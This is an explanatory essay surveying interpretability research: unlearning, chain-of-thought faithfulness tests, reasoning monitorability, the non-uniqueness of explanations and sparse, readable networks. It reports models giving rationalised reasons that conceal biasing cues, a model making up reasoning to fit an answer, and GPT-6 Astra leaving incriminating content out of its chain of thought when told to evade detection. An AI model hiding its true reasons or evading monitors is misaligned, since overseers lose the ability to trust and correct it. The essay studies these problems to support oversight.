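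Nobody knows the true location of a fact in an ordinary model, and comparing two methods of locating it shows only whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location themselves. They continued training two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on texts that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the weights available for this purpose. Three groups supplied the details to forget, and the other three supplied the details to keep.

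Existing unlearning methods performed well judging by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details. When the researchers restricted a simple gradient-based method to the right weights, it erased the details well and resisted the attacks. Knowing where details are stored can therefore help a great deal. However, the researchers had confined the details to separate sets of weights, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to separate them so cleanly.

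The damage done by removing knowledge from a model also depends on how much its representations overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and the same three unlearning methods. With every method, models whose representations overlapped less could forget the target knowledge with less damage to the rest. Knowing exactly where a fact is stored would not solve this problem if the same weights are also used for facts the model should keep.

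A map of where a model stores facts can also go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that circuits located before further training are a poor guide to how the weights later change, although factual knowledge in feedforward blocks seems to move less than other mechanisms. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes adjusting the relevant sparse-autoencoder entries while the model runs instead of editing the weights. A developer can easily undo this, but so can anyone else who has the weights, because the knowledge is still in them.

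## Asking the model for its reasons

Causal tracing takes many runs of a model to explain one answer. A model writes a chain of thought in plain language in the same run as its answer, and because the chain of thought comes first, it can influence the answer.

The model's answer may not depend on its chain of thought, or the chain of thought may affect the answer but leave out something else that mattered. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought necessary if altering it changes the answer, and points out that a necessary chain can still omit important information from the prompt. Researchers therefore damage the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, or plant a reason in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

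### Planting a reason

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known test of the first kind in May 2023. In one version, the prompt began with several solved multiple-choice questions whose answer was always (A). On a new question, the models wrote reasoning that led to (A) and did not mention the pattern.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) extended the test from three kinds of bias to nine and applied it to GPT-3.5. It measured the effect of a bias as how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured that answer than when it did not.

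| What the researchers added to the prompt | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact about the first letter of a wrong option | 14 |
| A user's suggestion that a wrong answer is right | 23 |
| The same question, already solved with a wrong answer | 36 |
| A black square beside the right answers in the examples and beside a wrong option in the question | 52 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 |

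The researchers read 1,040 responses that agreed with the bias, from GPT-3.5 and two retrained versions of it. For most biases, no response mentioned the influence. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4 percent of cases and the supplied argument in another 4 percent.

One question was what is most likely to produce stronger economic growth. The right answer was investment tax credits, but the prompt contained a solved copy of the question that gave "a falling stock of capital goods" as the answer. GPT-3.5 chose that option, with the explanation that a falling stock can mean businesses are investing in newer, more efficient technology. The explanation is wrong but coherent, and it doesn't refer to the solved copy. Such coherent but biased reasoning made up 27.2 percent of GPT-3.5's responses on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

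Chua and colleagues then trained the model to give the same reasoning with and without a user's suggestion. The effect of suggestions fell from 23 points to 3, and the effect of the eight other biases fell by an average of 37 percent. This training makes the stated reasons more accurate by reducing an unstated influence on the answer. It doesn't teach the model to report the influences that remain, and the retrained model never mentioned the user's suggestion in the responses the researchers checked.

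Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a bias. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that sometimes argued for "yes" both times when asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3 percent of question pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0 percent and DeepSeek R1 5.3 percent. The researchers attribute the contradictions to hidden leanings that the models then rationalise. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports more direct evidence from Anthropic's attribution graphs, which have revealed cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku made up reasoning to fit a given answer.

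### Damaging the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the chain of thought and left the questions unchanged. They tested a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30 percent of Huhulians own at least one TV, 24 percent of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2 percent.

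The researchers altered such chains in four ways:

- They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They had a model reword the text without seeing the question.
- They replaced the whole text with dots.

In the Huhulian example, the inserted mistake changed 24 percent to 20 percent. The model then calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The researchers describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2 percent, the model's original answer, is slightly closer to 6. If the model had picked 7.2, its answer would not have changed, and the test would have counted the reasoning as ignored even though the model had followed the mistake.

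The results varied greatly between tasks. The scores below summarise how often the answer changed across all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Cutting the text | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
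| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not simply benefiting from extra computation while it produced more text. Rewording hardly changed accuracy either, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words.

Model size also affected how much models relied on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models relied less on the reasoning, and models of any given size relied on it less when the problems were easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger, more capable models often produce less faithful reasoning.

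That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. A model that gets 96 percent of questions right both with and without reasoning can change its answer on at most about 8 percent of them, however faithful its explanations are. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found a strong linear correlation between this kind of unfaithfulness score and accuracy, after correcting for some weak models' tendency to favour a particular option. A student can also write out a correct derivation of a result she already knows. Lanham and colleagues themselves say that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled may still be faithful. Their test is better at showing whether a model needs its written reasoning than whether that reasoning is faithful.

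### Do reasoning models mention their hints?

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, to reach correct answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave three of these models a planted-reason test. They counted only questions on which a cue had changed the model's answer. A second model then judged whether the response described the cue's effect on the answer, rather than just repeating the cue.

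One question was which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The right answer is Mississippian, but the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured Hohokam. Two responses gave "Hohokam" as the answer. The first included the reason, which was to respect the professor's choice even though Mississippian seemed to fit best. The second left out the professor and stated that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds.

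| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black squares | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When a user merely asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model of either kind acknowledged that the question had changed its answer. The true rates of acknowledgment may be somewhat higher than the table suggests, because models also switch answers by chance on 1 to 5 percent of questions, and in those cases a response is correct not to attribute the switch to the cue.

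Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models do worse because developers train them with reward models, which score the whole response, including the reasoning. They had no access to developers' reward models, so they used GPT-4o instead. It strongly preferred responses that did not mention the cue. This is indirect evidence for the earlier conjecture that training on human ratings makes explanations less faithful.

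Reasoning models are still far from reliable on this test. According to *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that these models often don't mention factors that clearly influenced their answers. Exact rates are unreliable because they depend on the judge. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic judge rated 69.7 percent of responses faithful and another 82.6 percent. The same study found that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but not in the final answer, which is the only part many users read.

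### Reasoning the model cannot do without

A hint such as "the answer is (A)" takes no working out, so a model has little need to write about it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses this point to reply to these studies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It argues that researchers should look at cases where the model has to use its chain of thought to get the answer.

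METR gave three models mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to each answer. One of the 131 clues was an email exchange about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. A reply said that the target answer was 4 more than the pasta's original length, so the model had to calculate 3 + 8 + 4 = 15. METR also asked the models to solve the clues without written reasoning, to find out which clues required it.

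Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This result depends on counting a response as faithful if it does either. In an example METR made up to explain its definition, a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR would count this as faithful because the response shows all the steps from the clue to the answer, even though it gives a false explanation of where the numbers came from. Under the stricter rule that the model must mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and it acknowledges that this could have made them mention the clues more often.

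Even unfaithful chains of thought were informative. Given them but not the prompts, OpenAI's o3 model correctly identified 99.3 percent of the solutions that relied on a clue and 96.2 percent of those that did not.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, provide further evidence that need matters. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the model's reasoning, deleted the steps after it and made the model continue from there.

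| Questions | Normal accuracy | Corrupted step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had mostly altered numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others, so they also swapped the two kinds of corruption. Altered statements misled the model on only 6.5 percent of attempts at GSM8K, compared with 64.5 percent for altered numbers in harder arithmetic. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of corruption.

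A right answer after a corrupted step is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have read and corrected it. Jia and Mu's automatic judge classified between 4.0 and 89.2 percent of cases as ignoring the text, depending on how they worded its instructions. They also conclude that on easy tasks an observer learns nothing from the chain of thought. METR's results contradict this, since o3 could usually recognise from the chain of thought that a model had used a clue, even when the model could have understood the clue without writing anything.

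Another reply is that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that the share of cases counted as faithful rose steadily with the number of sampled responses. With 16 samples and a professor's hint, one small model came close to 90 percent, while two others stayed below 50. But if a single mention among the 16 samples makes a case count as faithful, a hint with only a 13 percent chance of being mentioned in each response would reach about 90 percent, and most users see only one response.

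The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation without further checks, but they support its continued use for communication and monitoring. METR agrees that people shouldn't take everything in a chain of thought at face value. The evidence supports trusting written reasoning more when the task is hard for the model, and checking separately for influences the model can act on without working anything out, such as flattery or a suggested answer. People who ask a model for its reasons often most want to know about these influences.

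### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Newer models may also write less revealing reasoning. When GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

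These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. They show that Astra can leave things out when told to, but they don't show that its ordinary explanations are less faithful. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's argument.

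The argument holds only as long as models need to write down their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends vectors through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each word. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other developers would take the design further, until models reasoned in a form people could not read. They were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning.

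### What a model can put into words

Even an honest report can include only what the model is able to report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal representations that a model can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a score for a vector h taken from the residual stream:

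scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J is a matrix of gradients, averaged over 1,000 texts, that describes how a small change in h affects the model's final vectors at the same and later positions. The function norm rescales the result and W converts it into logits, as at the end of the model. A high score for "spider" means that, on average across many contexts, h would make the model more likely to output "spider" now or later.

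In the middle layers, the lens often showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a larger set of such questions, swaps like this produced the expected answer 70 percent of the time. A model can therefore use an intermediate step that never appears in its text.

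These representations never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations. To test whether they matter especially for what the model reports, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the representation of each concept into a part the lens could express in a few words and a remainder. When they swapped the first part for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held about 93 percent of the variance, had this effect in 5 percent. The researchers had defined the lens by its effect on output, so some connection with what the model says was inevitable, but the size of the gap is informative.

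The model could also report a concept that researchers had planted in its activations. They added the direction for "lightning" while the model read a question about implanted thoughts, and it named lightning as the thought. The researchers had already supplied the claim that it had detected something, so this shows that the model could identify the concept, but not that it would have noticed it unprompted. Reports of experience are harder to interpret. Removing the strongest lens directions made the model describe its own experience more mechanically, but it also described other people's experience more mechanically.

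The removal experiments also support METR's argument. Removing these directions hurt the model's ability to solve mathematics problems directly much more than its ability to solve them with written reasoning. The researchers think writing out the steps replaces some of what the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

Other tasks did not depend on these representations. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

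The same happened with line lengths. When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal width, it broke them in about the right place. The lens showed no numbers during this task, and altering the directions for numbers made no difference. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and altering their directions changed the answer from 46 to 65. A user who asks the model why it broke a line may therefore get a correct character count that comes from a different representation than the one that determined the break.

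## Why large networks still cannot be fully explained

Better tools and more careful tests could fix many of the failures described so far, but some obstacles affect every method. Conflicting explanations can fit the same network equally well, an incomplete explanation cannot rule out a hidden behaviour, and a complete one may be too long for anyone to use.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

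In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit.

XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, including these two:

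(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)  
(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. A mechanistic explanation should identify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

The researchers first found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation. Each circuit had an average of 536 readings consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when the researchers swapped activations between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a combined total of 159 ways.

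One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. If we count both 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. Some of the readings probably arise only because the researchers allowed just yes-or-no operations, which ruled out describing the neuron as computing a sum. That restriction does not explain the 85 circuits, because the researchers counted them before interpreting any neurons.

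The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median number found by starting from circuits was 38. With five, it was 910,000, even though the count left out the largest circuits. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four functions. Language models perform many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations than these counts suggest, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

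More demanding tests can eliminate some candidate explanations. The clock and pizza networks, for example, gave identical answers, but comparing their logits showed that they used different algorithms. Further effort may not remove all the ambiguity, however, even in principle. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that a unique explanation is always attainable. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

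Someone who only wants to predict a network's behaviour may accept several explanations of it, just as physicists can accept two formulations of the same theory. Having several is more of a problem for an engineer who wants to remove a mechanism, because the explanations place that mechanism in different parts of the network.

### When any algorithm fits any network

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models. In this theory, if a network implements an algorithm, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

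An algorithm for completing "John gave a drink to" might need only one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. To test whether a model uses such a variable, researchers look for a part of its activations that they can swap between prompts to change the answer as the algorithm predicts. The variable may be spread over many neurons, so they first convert the activations to new coordinates, usually with a linear map such as a rotation, then make the swap and convert the result back.

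Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under a few further assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task then fits any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that every layer gives different inputs different activations and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it.

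Roughly, the map can use each activation as an identity number to look up what the algorithm would do with that input. After a swap, it can select an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, while the network only supplies the identity numbers.

The researchers showed that such maps can be learned in practice, using the name task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models had learned the task. With a sufficiently complex map, the algorithm fitted models of every size, and even fitted models with random weights with 100 percent accuracy. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training roughly tracked the model's own accuracy on the task.

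These results seem to favour linear maps, but the researchers could not justify that choice formally. They cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. A more flexible map might capture that information, but it might also produce structure that isn't in the network. Researchers never settled the same debate about how complex a probe should be.

The theorem implies that no amount of additional computing would make the unrestricted test informative. In practice, the problem is less severe. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed when they tested it on another. Testing on new names is a sensible check because a map that describes a real mechanism should work for them too, but passing does not prove that the explanation is unique.

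### Proving that something is absent

Developers and regulators often want to know that a network does not do something, such as deceive its users in rare circumstances. The argument that interpretability cannot establish this has three premises:

1. To show that a behaviour is absent, we must rule out every mechanism in the network that could produce it.
2. Every current explanation of a large network leaves part of the computation unexplained.
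3. The unexplained part could contain such a mechanism.

It follows that finding nothing suspicious in the explained part does not show that the behaviour is absent.

Large networks still cannot be fully explained, but it may be possible to rule out a mechanism without understanding the whole network. A mathematical proof could show a limit on what the unexplained part can do. Gross and colleagues proved such guarantees for very small networks, but shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. A developer could also delete the unexplained part and use only the rest. Anthropic's replacement models come close to this, but they often predicted a different next token from the original model.

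Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. Even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet only partly reconstructed the model's activations. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which his company, Anthropic, had found about 30 million. In a remark quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Anthropic's Chris Olah suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Even Nick Cammarata's more optimistic audit left a small remainder unexplained. How much remains unexplained depends on the effort put into explaining it, so this premise could become false.

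The third premise is only that a hidden mechanism is possible, and some gaps are more worrying than others. A mechanism for sustained deception would probably have to use information about the user and the task, which might let researchers notice it. A mechanism that responds to a rare trigger could be much smaller. Average measures of how much an explanation covers are a poor guide to such mechanisms, because one that is active once in a million conversations hardly affects them.

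The argument therefore rules out proof that a model has no hidden flaw, but passing an audit can still lower the estimated probability of one. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and an audit detects 80 percent of such flaws without raising false alarms. The audit will pass 920 models, of which 20 have the flaw, so a pass lowers the risk from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If the audit detects only 20 percent of flaws, the risk after a pass is still about 8 percent.

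An audit's detection rate is hard to measure. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately trained a flaw into a model and several other teams found it, some with interpretability tools. More exercises like this could produce an estimate, but only for planted flaws. Flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find, and nobody has a complete list of them to test an audit against.

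### The length of a complete account

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model that Tigges and colleagues studied in November 2026, has about 35 billion parameters, as its name indicates. Spending one second on each would take a person about 1,100 years without a break. Concepts are a fairer unit for measuring the task, since nobody would explain a network one weight at a time.

If each of the billion concepts in Amodei's figure had a ten-word description, the descriptions would total 10 billion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 228 years. If each concept influenced just ten others, there would also be 10 billion connections to describe, and it is these connections that would explain how the network reaches a decision.

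In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the difficulty of explaining large networks is inherent. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been much smaller. A shorter explanation has to leave out unusual cases, and many of the risks are in those cases.

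A network with many weights is not necessarily too complex to explain fully, because it can still do something simple, as the network for addition modulo 113 did.

A better version of the argument is that a complete account of a network would let us predict every output, so a computer could follow the account instead of running the network. The account therefore can't be shorter than the shortest program with the same behaviour. For a language model, that program would have to include a great many memorised facts, so although nobody knows its exact length, it would certainly be longer than a paragraph.

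This limit is a matter of principle, but it applies only to explaining the whole network at once. An account of a network could be searchable, like an encyclopaedia, so that nobody would have to read all of it. Explaining one decision might take only a few entries. The user would still have to trust that the search had found every relevant entry, which is the problem of absence again.

### Networks designed to be readable

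Developers could also build networks that are easier to explain from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from that list alone. To recognise a Northern Flicker, it might give scores for a red stripe, a black eye and dotted plumage. A birdwatcher can correct a wrong score for the red stripe, and the answer will change accordingly.

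People have to choose the concepts and usually label them in the training pictures. If the list omits something useful, the model either becomes less accurate or learns to pass the missing information through the concept scores, which then no longer mean what their names suggest. An ordinary deep network still converts the pixels to concepts. The design suits tasks where experts can agree on a short list, but nobody could write such a list for everything a language model discusses.

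In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in 1,000 nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

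One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects both single and double quotation marks, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

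Another circuit distinguishes lists from lists within lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list should dilute this average and cause an error. The model did make the error, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. This is impressive because the explanation let them predict a failure that few people would have guessed from the model's normal behaviour.

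Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, roughly a thousandth of the number in the Qwen model. They consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They also trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer, and report preliminary success in using the sparse copy to steer the original.

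Even these models are only partly explained. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Amodei expects a large model to contain millions of circuits. At a day each, interpreting one million would take 4,000 people one year. AI systems could do much of that work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually.

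Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations instead of the weights. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each feedforward block, but only eight can be active for each token. A language model used descriptions of 100 neurons to judge which texts would activate each one. It was right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the ordinary model's predictions.

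The researchers knew which directions their model's neurons added to the output, so they also used the model to test other methods. A sparse autoencoder recovered these directions poorly, even with the right number of entries and the right number active at once. Its average similarity to the true directions was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect, and a transcoder's was 0.71. If dictionaries do this badly under favourable conditions, there is reason to be cautious about their entries for a commercial model.

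The model's own circuits were incomplete too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons reproduced 95 percent of the probability that the full model gave to "eat". But when the researchers disabled only those 11, 20 percent of the probability remained, so other neurons can evidently contribute to the same prediction. A readable network can still contain mechanisms that a short explanation leaves out, and neither sparse design guarantees that only one explanation fits.

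### Is a full explanation still the goal?

Amodei argued that understanding AI models is urgent and achievable. He compared the goal to a medical scan that would reveal problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years, but he feared that powerful AI would arrive sooner. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

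A scan that finds most problems is a much more modest goal than a full explanation. The obstacles of uniqueness and length do not rule it out, just as a doctor can find a tumour without explaining every cell. The absence argument still limits what a clean scan would prove. Amodei's confidence rests largely on recent progress with features and circuits, and he acknowledges that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from this research.

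In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott call the same field's returns "roughly nonexistent". They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, which involves studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using those patterns to control models directly.

Their comparison is reasonable, but the track record they present includes work that isn't mechanistic, such as heatmaps, which were never meant to reverse-engineer a network. Hendrycks also has a stake in the outcome, because he helped develop representation engineering, the method he prefers. That method has the problem of absence too, since a pattern that controls honesty in the tested cases may fail in others.

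Google DeepMind, where Neel Nanda leads interpretability research, has moved towards partial and practical aims. In March 2025 its researchers announced that they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. According to AI Frontiers, the method had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Such tasks give researchers a clear way to find out that a method does not work, but they are less useful for dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

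In an October 2024 talk reported by the Spanish technology site Xataka, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that fundamental reasons would probably always prevent us from interpreting what happens inside neural networks, though we might get some interesting clues. He was more hopeful about dividing the process an AI uses to reach its answers into parts that people can interpret. People could then check each part separately, provided the answer depends on those parts and not on something the system leaves out.
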